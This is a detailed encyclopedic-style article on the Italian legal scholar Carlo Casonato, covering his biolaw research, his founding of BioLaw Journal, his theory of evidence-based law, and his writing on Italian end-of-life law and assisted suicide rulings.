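# Carlo Casonato: career in comparative public law, biolaw and artificial intelligence

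## Training, the Trento chair and the first research on biolaw, to 2013

Carlo Casonato is an Italian professor of comparative constitutional law at the University of Trento, in northern Italy. His main subject is biolaw (*biodiritto*), the law on medicine, the life sciences and related technologies as they affect people. It covers questions such as whether a patient may refuse life-sustaining treatment, or who may alter an embryo's genes. Casonato founded *BioLaw Journal* in 2014 with colleagues from three universities and sat on Italy's National Bioethics Committee. He also holds a Jean Monnet Chair on the law of artificial intelligence, a teaching and research post that the European Union co-funds.

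Bioethics, the moral inquiry into medicine and the life sciences, is related to biolaw but distinct from it. A person can think a practice morally wrong and still hold that the constitution forbids parliament to punish it. In his biolaw textbook, *Biodiritto*, Casonato (2023) traces the word "bioethics" to Fritz Jahr in 1927 and Van Rensselaer Potter in the early 1970s, who both used it to remind people of their responsibilities towards life on the planet.

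Comparative public law is the study of how different countries organise public power and protect rights; comparative constitutional law is the part that deals with constitutions. Casonato extended his work to medicine because he thinks constitutions exist to protect rights by limiting power of any kind, including economic and scientific power. People who control research, drugs and treatment hold power over others at birth, in illness and at death, so he considers medicine a proper subject for constitutional lawyers.

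He also relies on what Italian lawyers call the personalist principle, the idea that the state exists for the person as they actually live in society. In a retrospective essay for the tenth anniversary of *BioLaw Journal*, Casonato (2025) ties this principle to Article 3 of the Italian constitution, whose first paragraph declares citizens equal before the law and whose second commits the Republic to removing the economic and social obstacles that stop people from developing fully. A person with a legal right to palliative care but no hospice within reach would be an example of the gap between formal rights and social conditions that worries him.

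### Education and posts

Little public record exists of Casonato's training. Neither the short profile on the University of Trento's website nor the university's longer biography for its Jean Monnet team lists a degree, a doctorate or any appointment date. In the 2025 essay he credits the journal's comparative habits partly to the training that "many of us" had at Trento, which suggests an early connection with the university but does not establish where he took his degree. He was a full professor by April 2018. Chiesa Cattolica's *Il nuovo Comitato nazionale per la Bioetica* (2018) lists him among the new committee's members as *ordinario* of comparative constitutional law. He may have been promoted much earlier.

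Descriptions of the chair vary between comparative constitutional law and comparative public law because the Italian state groups university subjects into official sectors. A 1994 decree put seven subjects into the comparative public law sector, including comparative constitutional law, comparative administrative law and Anglo-American public law. The sector reappeared under the code IUS/21 after a reorganisation in 1999. A professor can therefore teach comparative constitutional law while officially belonging to the comparative public law sector.

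The sources give more detail about Casonato's visiting posts than about his degrees, but no dates for either. He was a visiting fellow at Yale, in the Law School and the Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and at Oxford's Institute of European and Comparative Law. He was also a visiting professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, part of the Illinois Institute of Technology, hosted by a centre for science, law and technology. The shorter Trento profile also lists the University of the Basque Country in Spain. An author's note to Casonato (2020), in *El bioderecho en el siglo XXI*, mentions Berkeley, which neither Trento profile includes. At Trento, he is the rector's delegate and vice-president of the university's research ethics committee. The university credits him with more than 160 publications as author or editor, over 20 of them books.

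### The BioDiritto project

The main source for the beginnings of this research is Casonato's own 2025 account of the BioDiritto project, which he had led for more than twenty years. According to him, the project began in 2002 with funding from the University of Trento and took up questions that the wider public did not yet know about and that lawyers seldom addressed.

Two texts from 2005 illustrate those questions. One was a short legal commentary on producing and selecting embryos to save an existing child with leukaemia. The other was a lecture in Bolzano that December, in a series run by the provincial ethics committee. In the lecture, *Le dichiarazioni anticipate di trattamento*, Casonato (2005) said that Italian law on advance directives, the instructions people leave for a time when they can no longer choose, was uncertain and full of gaps. Some provisions were relevant, but none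 made clear whether such instructions had legal effect.

The larger step came when FIRB 2006, a national fund for basic research, included "Biodiritto" (biolaw) in its list of topics for the first time. Casonato recalls that most people did not know the term and some distrusted it. His group, which had been working on biolaw for years, applied for funding.

Three universities shared the grant. Casonato worked in Trento with Cinzia Piciocchi, and later with Simone Penasa, Marta Tomasi and Lucia Busatta. The Ferrara unit included the constitutional lawyer Roberto Bin and the geneticist Guido Barbujani, and Paolo Veronesi joined later. Antonio D'Aloia led the work in Naples. Tomasi (2024), in *Curriculum vitae di Marta Tomasi*, names Casonato as coordinator of the whole project. The project's title translates as "The impact of biotechnological innovations on the rights of the person: an interdisciplinary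 and comparative study".

Casonato says the grant brought public lawyers, especially constitutional and comparative lawyers, into a subject where moral philosophers and philosophers of law had until then done most of the thinking.

That also changed the questions, from philosophical ones such as whether an embryo has moral standing to constitutional ones such as whether parliament may fix by statute how many embryos a doctor creates, when the right number differs from patient to patient. Italy's law no. 40 of 2004, on assisted reproduction, had set a limit of three. The Constitutional Court struck down that limit in 2009, in a judgment one can support without deciding what an embryo is.

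Università di Trento's *Lista pubblicazioni, partecipazioni a convegni e missioni all'estero* records the Trento unit's output. Casonato wrote on how authority over consent to treatment is divided between the national government and the regions, compared health systems, and in July 2009 gave a paper on informed consent at a seminar held at the Constitutional Court. With Penasa and Radhika Rao, he examined an Andalusian statute on somatic cell nuclear transfer, the cloning technique that moves the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. Penasa compared Italy's law on assisted reproduction, which he classed as "value oriented", with Spain's "procedure oriented" one. Other members of the unit worked on genetic data, police DNA databases, biobanks (stores of human tissue for research) and the ownership of plant genetic resources. Between 2009 and 2012, Casonato, Piciocchi and Veronesi edited three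 volumes from an annual forum on biolaw.

Scholars from other branches of law were entering this philosophers' field at about the same time as the constitutional lawyers. The same list includes chapters by Casonato and several colleagues in the multi-volume *Trattato di biodiritto*, published in 2010 and 2011 under the general editorship of Stefano Rodotà and Paolo Zatti, both scholars of private law. One of the volume editors, Stefano Canestrari, is a professor of criminal law. The Trento group therefore brought a public-law and comparative approach to the field, more than law as such. The group still treated the matter as open in 2019, when Casonato and four Trento colleagues published an essay titled "Biodiritto costituzionale. O no?" ("Constitutional biolaw. Or not?"), which the Università di Padova catalogue includes.

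### From *Introduzione al biodiritto* to *Biodiritto*

Casonato's textbook *Introduzione al biodiritto* reached its third edition, fully revised, in 2012, while the grant was producing its last results. Eleven years later he replaced it with a new book, *Biodiritto*, instead of preparing a fourth edition. In the preface he explains that the law had changed too much, from the earliest stages of life to euthanasia, and that the Covid-19 pandemic had reopened problems people thought they had solved. The new book has seven chapters, twice as many as the old one, and mixes teaching with research, which he admits makes it longer and adds footnotes.

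Casonato's method starts from the reasons the life sciences are hard to regulate, which the 2020 article summarizes. Legislators and judges often lack the scientific knowledge, and the subject divides people morally, so the law may not address it. Scientific findings change quickly, while people need legal rules stable enough to plan by. Cases also differ so much that a single general rule can unfairly treat unlike cases alike. Casonato wants a biolaw that is "open, updated and attentive", meaning open to scientific expertise and to people who disagree on ethics, revised as knowledge changes, and attentive to the particular case.

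He acknowledges that these aims conflict. Rewriting a rule every year keeps it up to date but gives people little certainty, and a rule tailored to each case may violate the equality it is meant to serve.

*Biodiritto* compares national laws in order to evaluate them. It sorts them into models according to how much they impose and how much they permit, with end-of-life decisions as the main example. It then tests them for reasonableness, which Casonato divides into rationality, coherence and proportionality. Roughly, a law should rest on sound facts, fit with the rest of the legal system, and restrict people no more than its purpose requires. He offers this as one possible standard and devotes part of the chapter to its limits.

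Scientific evidence has a constitutional role in this scheme. Casonato reads the Constitutional Court's case law as requiring legislatures to consider the evidence on whether a substance heals or harms, rather than regulate medical matters by political discretion alone. He does not conclude that scientists should govern. Majorities make legal rules, though they cannot make scientific ones, and he wants both kinds open to challenge. He pairs James Madison's remark that men are not angels, and so need checks on their power, with Karl Popper's demand that scientists expose their theories to refutation.

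### The reply to Steven Pinker

The opening chapter of *Biodiritto* uses this view of power to argue against the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In 2015 Pinker wrote in the *Boston Globe* that the main moral goal of bioethics today is to "get out of the way." He objected to ethicists who slow research with red tape and moratoria in the name of vague principles such as dignity, or who spread panic about speculative harms in a distant future. He granted that people need protection from identifiable harm, but argued that existing rules on safety and consent already give them plenty.

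Casonato concedes that philosophers and lawyers have fairly regularly put unreasonable obstacles in the way of research. He points to the psychologist Jonathan Baron's criticisms of research ethics committees and to the limits in law no. 40 that the Constitutional Court gradually removed. But he argues that bad supervision does not justify having none, and cites the conduct of drug companies as evidence.

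One case concerns fentanyl, a painkiller that cancer patients use. Johnson & Johnson's patent expired in 2005, and Sandoz, a subsidiary of Novartis, could have sold a cheaper generic version in the Netherlands. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen-Cilag signed a "co-promotion agreement" that paid Sandoz more than it stood to earn from the generic, and Sandoz stayed out of the market. The arrangement ended in December 2006, when a third company was preparing to enter. In 2013 the European Commission found a breach of EU competition law. It fined Novartis a little over €5 million and Johnson & Johnson what Casonato calls "only" about €10 million.

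In Italy the dispute was over two drugs for a common eye disease of old age, the cheap Avastin and the much more expensive Lucentis. The Italian competition authority found that Roche and Novartis had colluded since 2011 to exaggerate the differences between them, presenting Avastin as less safe so that doctors would avoid it. In 2014 it fined each company more than €90 million. The companies appealed, and in 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, upheld the fines after referring questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

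Casonato also cites the price of sofosbuvir, a very effective hepatitis C drug. Gilead spent $11.2 billion to acquire it and bring it to market, and took in $35 billion in a little over two years. Italy at first gave the drug only to the sickest patients.

Casonato does not oppose patents or profit. In 1978 the Constitutional Court struck down Italy's ban on patenting medicines, partly because the ban held back research and so harmed health. He accepts that reasoning and applies it to the companies. He argues that if a patent is lawful because it serves research and health, a firm that uses its position to keep a medicine from patients treats the means as the end.

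The drug cases only partly answer Pinker, though. Competition authorities punished the fentanyl and Avastin agreements without help from bioethics, and the wrongdoing was in how companies sold existing drugs, so Pinker could condemn both deals and still want ethics committees to leave laboratories alone. The cases support Casonato's broader claim that people in and around science will abuse power when nobody checks them, but they don't show that a principle such as dignity is the right check.

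Casonato also cites a survey of British researchers, published by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in 2014, that deals more directly with research. In it, 58% of respondents knew of scientists who felt tempted or pressed to compromise on integrity and standards. Casonato's 2020 article contains an earlier version of the same reply and notes that the survey collected no evidence of what followed from that pressure.

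### After the grant

Casonato recalls that when the FIRB project formally ended, the group behind these books had to decide whether to continue and came close to giving up the subject. Public interest was growing, partly because of the Welby and Englaro cases on refusing life-sustaining treatment, and genetics was advancing faster than lawyers could follow. But some legal academics still resisted genuinely interdisciplinary work.

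The project survived, and in 2025 Casonato wrote that it was "now" the BioLaw Laboratory. The change of name seems to have been gradual. *Curriculum Vitae Elisabetta Pulice* dates Pulice's work with BioDiritto from 2014 and her membership of the laboratory from 2024, while *BioLaw Lab Research*, a research call from the Università di Trento, describes the laboratory as part of the project. According to Casonato, the group stayed together after the grant because it decided to start its own journal and make it free to read.

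## BioLaw Journal from 2014

### A joint foundation

Casonato remembers the decision to start a free journal as a gamble. The University of Trento calls him the journal's "founder and chief editor", though he did not found it alone. According to BioLaw Journal's *Call for Papers* (2014), the journal grew out of cooperation between research groups at Trento, Ferrara and Parma. The first steering committee consisted of Casonato, Roberto Bin of Ferrara, and Antonio D'Aloia, whose group had moved from Naples to Parma.

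Casonato was editor in chief, and his Trento colleagues did much of the practical work. In the first editorial he thanked Lucia Busatta, Marta Tomasi and Simone Penasa, with Elisabetta Pulice and Antonio Zuccaro, for making the issue possible. Lorenzo Chieffi's group in Naples later added a fourth editorial board, and the journal went from three issues a year to four. D'Aloia, who hosted the tenth-anniversary conference in Parma, still gives Casonato the leading role, writing in *BioLaw Journal: 10 anni dopo* (2025) that the real host in matters of biolaw is Casonato.

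The first issue of the BioLaw Journal came out in May 2014. Casonato (2022) gives that date in *Un'esperienza editoriale di nuovo stampo*, but his 2025 anniversary essay gives October. The issue's masthead (BioLaw Journal, 2014) gives the month as May and lists a registration with the Trento court dated 11 April, and the archive entry for BioLaw Journal's *Index* (2014) gives 26 May. The October date may come from confusion with the second issue, since the editors were accepting papers for it until 5 September.

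The first issue's theme was health "beyond illness", the growing demand for medical help from people who are not ill, such as those with a genetic predisposition or a wish to improve their memory. It also had a forum in which members of the scientific committee answered questions about law and the life sciences. Bin and Busatta, who introduced the answers, found broad agreement that Italian judges were standing in for a parliament that legislated late or not at all. Opinions differed more on working across disciplines. Most contributors thought it useful, but those who dealt with other disciplines every day stressed how hard it was.

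### The case for evidence-based law

Casonato's article in the issue, *Evidence Based Law* (2014), is the fullest early statement of how he thinks science should bear on law. The title adapts the name of evidence-based medicine, the practice of choosing treatments by tested results.

He begins by arguing that science cannot determine when pregnancy begins in law, or how much protection an embryo should have at each stage of development. A biologist can only describe how egg and sperm fuse, how the embryo implants about a week later, and how the first trace of a nervous system forms about a week after that. Countries with the same science can therefore define an embryo, or even death, differently.

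In Casonato's argument, scientific findings bear on a statute's constitutionality through the right to health, which Article 32 of the Italian constitution protects. Whether a treatment helps or harms a patient is a medical question that parliament cannot settle by vote. A statute that bans an effective treatment or imposes a harmful one therefore violates the right to health, unless a weightier constitutional interest justifies it. The conflict with science reveals this violation but does not by itself make the law unconstitutional. Science thus serves as what Italian lawyers call an "interposed parameter", a standard outside the constitution that courts use to test whether a statute is constitutional. Casonato gives a scientific finding more weight the more widely scientists accept it.

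Casonato relies on two judgments of the Constitutional Court. In 2002 the court struck down a law of the Marche region that had suspended electroconvulsive therapy and some kinds of psychosurgery until the health ministry ruled on whether they worked. The region had not studied the treatments or adopted anyone else's study of them, and the court held that decisions on the merits of a therapy could not come from "pure political discretion". In 2009 the court ruled against the three-embryo limit in assisted reproduction, by which parliament had imposed a procedure described in the medical literature as a risk to women's health.

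The 2009 case supports the argument better than the 2002 one. In 2002, the Marche region lost because it had not looked at the evidence, which at the time showed only that the treatments might work. That ruling establishes a duty to investigate before banning a therapy. Casonato's stronger claim, that well-accepted findings can decide whether a law is valid, requires cases in which the medical evidence is clear. It also depends on judges being able to tell which findings are well accepted, and he says little about how they would do this.

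Casonato doubts that other countries could copy this doctrine as it stands, because it depends on features of the Italian system. But he finds a weaker version in many places. In its ruling on night flights at Heathrow, for example, the European Court of Human Rights said that a government must carry out proper studies before deciding such complex questions.

The constitutional lawyer Paolo Carrozza went further in the same issue's forum, asking in *Quali sono le caratteristiche del rapporto fra diritto e scienze della vita?* (2014) what scientific value a rule about birth, life or death could have if medicine and biology could not verify it. Casonato's position is more modest and easier to defend, since no experiment could verify a rule about when an embryo deserves protection.

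Casonato wants permanent, independent bodies with members from several disciplines to present evidence to politicians before they decide on a law. He does not propose giving scientists seats in parliament. His models are the Warnock Committee, whose work preceded Britain's 1990 act on embryology; Spain's Palacios commission on assisted reproduction; and the public consultations on bioethics that French law requires every five years. He thinks such bodies make the reasons for a law easier to check and the law itself more likely to work.

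In Casonato's view, Italy had been "science-blind". One of his examples is the 2008 guidelines on assisted reproduction, a treatment reserved for infertile couples. The guidelines counted a man with HIV as infertile because he had to use contraception to avoid infecting his partner. Casonato calls this interpretive acrobatics. He also finds the rule discriminatory, since it covered HIV and hepatitis B and C but no other sexually transmitted disease.

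When people disagree about morals and evidence cannot settle the matter, Casonato relies on open procedure. He adapts a Latin maxim to say that plurality, rather than truth or authority, makes the law. In his view, each side should take part and compromise on everything except the few points it cannot give up, which a right of conscientious objection might protect.

### Editorial policy and its difficulties

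At a September 2021 seminar on what constitutional law journals are for, a speaker recalled the legal historian Paolo Grossi's old question of whether a law journal should simply record what happens or pursue a definite cultural policy. Casonato answered that the BioLaw Journal did both. The editors put forward their own views in editorials and articles, and they also publish work they disagree with, provided its method is sound. He admitted that they had arrived at this approach almost without noticing.

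On the most divisive subjects, the editors seek out disagreement. They have held forums on end-of-life decisions by adults and by minors, assisted reproduction and abortion, inviting authors with different and even opposite convictions. Casonato thought it helped that the editors disagreed among themselves.

He also complained that Italian universities proclaim interdisciplinary work more than they reward it. Every grant application has a heading for it, but a young lawyer who works with geneticists may find it harder to win recognition and promotion than one who stays within the field. He contrasted this with countries where the number of chairs and centres in "law and science" or "law and literature" keeps growing.

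The other complaint was about peer review. Referees for the journal fairly often reached sharply different verdicts on the same article, but Casonato was more worried that they seemed to be using different methods. He suspected that this happened because biolaw touches people's deepest convictions and because its authors and referees come from different disciplines. He suggested that *Quaderni costituzionali*, the constitutional law journal that had organised the seminar, lead a discussion on common methods, training for referees and possibly paying them.

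Paolo Veronesi of Ferrara (2025), in *I primi dieci anni di BioLaw Journal*, criticises some of the journal's referees for being decidedly more conservative in approach than the authors they judge, who are often young. Under the journal's *Publication ethics*, two referees read each manuscript without knowing who wrote it. If they disagree, the steering committee decides, sometimes after a third opinion. The editors' fairness therefore matters most for articles that divide the referees.

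### Ten years of issues

In *I numeri del biodiritto* (2025), Vanessa Lando, a research fellow at Trento, sorts every article from the journal's first ten years by subject. She counts 888 contributions, excluding editorials, in 42 issues, eight of them special issues. Just under a fifth of the contributions (167) are in foreign languages, mostly English and Spanish. The largest special issue, from 2020, runs to 788 pages and has 88 essays on the law of the Covid-19 pandemic, about a tenth of the decade's contributions.

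Items on the end of life rose from 30 in the journal's first five years to 69 in the second five. Growth in the journal may explain some of this increase, but probably not all of it, since items on the beginning of life rose only from 55 to 58. Artificial intelligence became the leading subject of the second period.

ANVUR, the Italian agency that evaluates universities and research, added BioLaw Journal to its list of "Class A" journals for legal sciences in 2018 and for moral philosophy in 2025, according to the journal's *About the Journal*. In law and philosophy, articles in Class A journals count towards the national qualification that Italian scholars need before a university can appoint them as professors.

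The first listing plainly had not satisfied Casonato, since he made his complaint about interdisciplinary work three years after it. The second listing addresses a small part of that complaint, because a moral philosopher can now get the same kind of credit as a lawyer for writing in the journal.

### The anniversary essay and the question of pluralism

In his 2025 essay, Casonato sums up the journal's first decade in three words: curiosity, dissatisfaction and person. By curiosity he means a willingness to cross the borders of one's discipline and country. He connects it with the journal's cover, which shows the diver painted in a tomb at Paestum in the fifth century BC, passing from one state to another with his eyes wide open. By person he means the personalist principle. He quotes a final report of the group's national research project, which described the person as a bundle of concrete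 experiences, interests and duties that do not always fit together.

Casonato's dissatisfaction is political, and he says he is speaking more personally here. He is dissatisfied with law, mostly legislation, that the strong use against the vulnerable and majorities use against minorities. He judges such law by Article 16 of the French Declaration of 1789, under which a society that neither guarantees rights nor separates powers has no constitution.

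He then criticises current political majorities, "not only Italian", without naming a party or a government. He sees an authoritarian logic of repression and exploitation in their policies on end-of-life choices, the treatment of immigrants, abortion and surrogacy, and in a drift towards private health care. He also accuses them of concentrating power and weakening the checks on it, starting with the courts.

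This is strong language from the editor of a journal that invites all sides to write. The policy Casonato described in 2021 is a partial defence, because it lets editors argue for their own views under their own names. But in the same passage he says that the journal itself has tried to call people back to constitutional principles, and that this is more necessary with today's majorities. A supporter of the Italian ban on surrogacy could reasonably read that as the journal taking a side.

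His colleague D'Aloia calls the journal a training ground for pluralism, where people who disagree on many questions have learned to listen to one another. Veronesi, another colleague, concedes that some lines of thought prevail in it, but says dissenting voices come through as well. He has also noticed that authors with radical positions, in either direction, write more moderately there than elsewhere, though he says this may be only an impression. In his own essay, which is not especially moderate, he calls Italy's ban on selling cultivated meat, passed before anyone could sell it, proof of "mental confusion".

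The first scientific committee is some evidence for the editors' side, since it included both Stefano Rodotà, a leading secular defender of people's right to decide about their own bodies, and Laura Palazzani, a legal philosopher at a Catholic university in Rome. Nobody has published a count of the positions the journal's articles take. Lando sorted the articles by subject, so her figures cannot show how often the journal has printed, for example, a defence of the existing limits on assisted suicide.

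Casonato's criticism is also better supported on some points than on others. In 2014 he reported that most constitutional courts, even in liberal states, accepted bans on assisted suicide. Italy's Constitutional Court has since changed the law on this, and Veronesi points out that parliament has still not legislated after three clear rulings. People on either side of the moral question can accept the constitutional argument that a majority is ignoring the Court. The essay makes no comparable argument on surrogacy, where calling the restriction authoritarian assumes an answer to the question the journal's forums are meant to leave open.

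### The journal in 2026

The editors of BioLaw Journal have kept its earlier subjects and added new ones. *No. 1 (2026)*, published in May, opens with an editorial by Marco Pertile on artificial intelligence in armed conflict. It also has articles on assisted suicide in the Italian health service, the right to a dignified death recognised by the Colombian court, genetic data, medical cannabis and single-use plastic.

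BioLaw Journal's July issue, *No. 2 (2026)*, is mainly about population decline and new kinds of family, with an editorial by Chieffi and fourteen articles on the theme. Veronesi, Piciocchi, Busatta and Tomasi wrote for it, on subjects from the constitutional concept of the family to migration. Other authors write about frozen embryos, the 2024 law on surrogacy and a European citizens' initiative on abortion. The issue has 735 pages, compared with about 281 in the first issue in 2014. Casonato has no article in either 2026 issue.

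## End-of-life law, health law and the National Bioethics Committee

Casonato was writing about the end of life well before BioLaw Journal existed, usually in response to a case or bill that Italians were already debating.

### Refusing treatment: Welby and Englaro

Piergiorgio Welby had muscular dystrophy and depended on a ventilator. He was fully conscious and asked doctors to turn it off. In December 2006 an anaesthetist sedated him and turned off the ventilator. The following year a judge in Rome cleared the anaesthetist of any crime.

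Eluana Englaro had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1992, and her father wanted doctors to stop feeding her by tube. In October 2007 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, set two conditions for allowing this. The vegetative state had to be irreversible by recognised medical standards, and there had to be clear and convincing evidence that the patient would have refused tube feeding, based on her earlier statements or on her personality, way of life and beliefs. Judges in Milan found that Englaro's case met both conditions, and she died in February 2009.

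Parliament was by then considering the Calabrò bill, which would have stopped people from refusing artificial feeding in an advance directive. Casonato published a critique of the bill eight days after Englaro's death, according to the Università di Trento list, and presented a fuller one at a meeting in Rome a month later. *Riflessioni sul fine vita. La tutela multilivello dell'autodeterminazione individuale* (Casonato, 2009), presented there, argued that patients already had a constitutional right to refuse treatment, which parliament could not take away by ordinary statute.

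Casonato relies mainly on Article 32 of the constitution, under which only a law can make a treatment compulsory, and that law must respect the human person. He disagrees with lawyers who thought the article's drafters meant only to rule out forced sterilisation and experiments like those of the Nazis. He says the drafters also discussed vaccination, abortion and genetics, and rejected a proposal to give citizens a duty to protect their own health. The Constitutional Court has since held that a compulsory treatment must protect other people's health as well as the patient's. On that reading, the state can never force treatment on competent adults only for their own good.

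Casonato also explains why the decision belongs to the patient even though the doctor knows more. The patient needs to hear about technical matters such as success rates and side effects. But whether to be kept alive by a machine depends on how people see themselves and what they consider a dignified life, and Casonato regards that as a moral choice.

This is harder to apply to patients who, like Englaro, can no longer decide. Casonato describes two ways of treating them. The approach he calls "biological" keeps the body alive whatever the person used to want, since they might have changed their mind. The "biographical" approach tries to work out what that person would have chosen. He prefers it because the biological approach ignores everything about the patient except the body.

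Italy had no statute on advance directives in 2009. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine, and the Italian code of medical ethics required doctors only to take a patient's earlier wishes into account. Casonato infers from this that doctors may not ignore a directive, that those who depart from it must give reasons, and that the only good reason is a change in the circumstances the patient had in mind. This is a broad reading of "take into account", and he admits that he is relying on the leeway the vague wording gives him.

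The sharpest dispute was over whether tube feeding is medical treatment or basic care. In 2005 a majority of the National Bioethics Committee, which Casonato later joined, had said that doctors always owe food and water to patients in a vegetative state. If tube feeding is basic care, Article 32 may not give anyone a right to refuse it. Casonato answered that it is medical treatment, since anyone other than a doctor would face a charge of practising medicine illegally for fitting a stomach tube. He added that consent also rests on the constitution's guarantees of inviolable rights and personal liberty, so tube feeding would not become compulsory even if Article 32 did not cover it.

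Another weakness of the Calabrò bill was that it did not expressly stop people from refusing a ventilator in advance. Supporters of the exception for feeding argued that death by dehydration was cruel. Casonato asked whether suffocation was any less cruel, and said that doctors should in any case sedate the patient.

The bill never became law. In December 2017 parliament passed Law 219/2017, which settled the point as Casonato had wanted. It confirms that patients may refuse life-sustaining treatment, including artificial feeding and hydration, and gives legal effect to advance directives and to care plans that doctor and patient draw up together. Penasa's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists *Consenso informato e DAT*, a 2018 book on the new rules that he wrote with Casonato and M. Ridolfi.

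Casonato was one of five constitutional lawyers who later answered questions about the law for Caruso, Pollicino and colleagues (2021), in *Il fine vita e il legislatore pensante*. He thought well of the law but listed several gaps. It has no procedure for patients who lose capacity without leaving instructions. He suggested adopting the French procedure, in which a group of professionals tries to establish what the patient would have wanted and whether treatment still has a point. Parents decide for minors, and doctors need only consider the minors' own wishes. The law treats capacity as something a person either has or lacks, which fits dementia badly. Parliament also provided no new money for training doctors and informing the public, although the law relies on both.

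### The rulings on assisted suicide

By 2021 Casonato regarded the right to refuse treatment as beyond dispute. The separate question of assisted dying reached the Constitutional Court through the death of Fabiano Antoniani, a disc jockey known as DJ Fabo. An accident had left him blind and paralysed. In February 2017 the campaigner Marco Cappato drove Antoniani to Switzerland, where Antoniani died by assisted suicide. Cappato then reported himself to the Italian authorities. The penal code made any help with a suicide punishable by five to twelve years in prison.

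In order 207/2018 the Court found that an absolute ban went too far in cases like Antoniani's, but it postponed its decision for eleven months so that parliament could legislate. Parliament did not. In judgment 242/2019 the Court therefore ruled that helping is no crime if the patient meets four conditions:

- an irreversible illness
- physical or psychological suffering that the patient finds intolerable
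- dependence on life-sustaining treatment
- the ability to make free and informed decisions

A public health facility must check these conditions and consult an ethics committee. No doctor has to take part.

Most later litigation has been about life-sustaining treatment. D'Aloia notes that in judgment 135/2024 the Court widened the meaning of the phrase, as lower courts had begun to do. The Court kept the requirement, but held that patients who need such treatment and refuse to start it are in the same position as those already receiving it.

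At the start of 2026, parliament had still not passed a statute on assisted suicide. A patient could refuse any treatment, and could lawfully get help to die if the Court's four conditions were met. Killing a patient at the patient's request was still a crime.

### Three models of national law

Casonato usually approaches these questions by sorting countries into groups, and he has changed the groups several times. *Il consenso informato. Profili di diritto comparato*, the paper he gave at the Constitutional Court in July 2009, divided them into "prevailingly permissive" and "prevailingly impositive". Casonato (2011) called them "partially open" and "partially closed". He qualified the labels because he found no country at either extreme. None of the countries he studied recognised a right to die, and none required people to be kept alive artificially beyond what they themselves considered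 dignified.

Those pairs were about consent to treatment. Several countries then legalised assisted dying, and Casonato's *Il Principio di autodeterminazione. Una modellistica per inizio e fine vita* (2022) proposed three models that cover both assisted dying and abortion. In the "exclusive" model, the person's decision is enough, or nearly enough. In the "excluding" model, it has no weight. In the "concurrent" model, it counts alongside other requirements, typically a serious illness and intolerable suffering. He puts Canada, Spain, Austria and Italy in the concurrent group.

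Casonato finds no country in the exclusive group, though he thinks the German Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that way in February 2020. The judges said that the right to end one's life does not depend on being ill and that nobody has to justify the decision to the state. Casonato keeps Germany out of the group because, he says, requirements about illness and suffering still applied there. That is doubtful, since German criminal law does not generally punish helping with a freely chosen suicide, whether or not the person who dies is ill.

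His account of the excluding model is more useful, because it covers what prosecutors and juries do. Spanish prosecutors hardly ever brought cases, even before Spain changed its law. In 2010 the chief prosecutor for England and Wales published a policy that made charges less likely when the helper had acted from compassion and tried to dissuade the person. Some American juries refused to convict. Casonato calls this leniency "bio-equity", after the English courts of equity, which softened a common law that had become too rigid. He also notes that people cannot rely on it, because it is not written into law.

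Casonato finds that the law has traditionally left dying patients less freedom than pregnant women seeking an abortion, even though the decision to have an abortion conflicts directly with another interest, that of the foetus, and a dying patient's decision involves no such conflict. He accepts that other concerns matter at the end of life, such as pressure on vulnerable people and the risk of a slippery slope, but he treats them as reasons for safeguards and strict conditions.

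### Equality and self-determination

Before the Court ruled, Casonato (2018) argued in *I limiti all'autodeterminazione individuale al termine dell'esistenza* that absolute bans on assisted suicide have cruel consequences for severely ill people, discriminate between patients according to illness and physical condition, and conflict with the principles of a constitutional state.

In the 2022 article, Casonato observes that the Court gave self-determination independent weight in its 2018 order but relied on an argument about equality and discrimination in its 2019 judgment. A patient on life support may lawfully have it withdrawn and die, but for someone like Antoniani that death would be slow and, in his own eyes, degrading. The Court reasoned that if the value of life does not prevent the withdrawal, it cannot be an absolute obstacle to helping him die faster.

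Dependence on life support became a condition because the comparison works only for patients who are on it. Casonato thinks parliament should remove this condition. Some patients want to die to avoid a ventilator or a feeding tube, and the rule as it stood in 2019 required them to accept one first. Others have a condition that makes a feeding tube medically impossible, so they lose access by chance. He also says that no other country in his concurrent group has such a requirement. The 2024 judgment resolves his objection about patients who refuse to start treatment, but it doesn't help people in intolerable pain who don't need life support.

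Casonato also argues that a rule that gives more disabled patients fewer options may violate Article 3 of the constitution, which guarantees equality. Antoniani was able to kill himself because he could still move his jaw to bite a button that released the drug. Had he been completely paralysed, someone else would have had to release it, which would have been homicide.

Campaigners tried to change this with a referendum that would have repealed part of the article on killing a consenting person. Casonato shared their aim but doubted the method, because killing a healthy adult who consented might have become lawful, depending on how judges read the remaining text. On 1 February 2022 he suggested that the Court could reject the question as unclear. The Court blocked the referendum two weeks later, but on the ground that repeal would leave human life without the minimum protection the constitution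 requires.

### Tripodina's objection

Chiara Tripodina, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Eastern Piedmont, gave the strongest opposing view in the 2021 debate. She denies that the Court created any right to assisted suicide. She argues that a right exists only where somebody has a matching duty, and the Court said expressly that no doctor has a duty to help, so the patient has at most a freedom to ask.

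She also thinks the Court should have left the matter to parliament, because the constitution neither requires nor forbids assisted suicide and the choice is therefore political. Parliament had just made that choice in Law 219/2017, which offered patients like Antoniani the withdrawal of treatment under deep sedation and provided that patients could not demand treatments contrary to law.

Casonato's answers address both points, though the participants answered the same questions separately and he was not replying to her. On the duty, he says an individual doctor may decline, but the health service must find a way to help a patient who meets the four conditions. He draws a comparison with the Englaro case, in which administrative courts ruled against the Lombardy region for refusing to carry out the Cassation judgment. In the 2022 article he also says some local health authorities acted unlawfully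 by refusing even to consider requests, as one in the Marche had done.

The comparison with Englaro supports Casonato less than he suggests, because her father had a judgment about her in particular. In 2019 the Court told public facilities to check the conditions and the method. Casonato therefore has a strong argument when an authority ignores a request, but his claim that it must also supply the help goes beyond what the Court wrote.

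Casonato says that most ethically sensitive questions are also constitutional ones, so the Court cannot always leave them to parliament. He thinks the eleven-month delay was a fair compromise, because a warning alone would have left the violation in place. His underlying disagreement with Tripodina is over whether there was a violation. If withdrawing treatment under sedation was an adequate answer to Antoniani's suffering, the Court had no violation to remedy.

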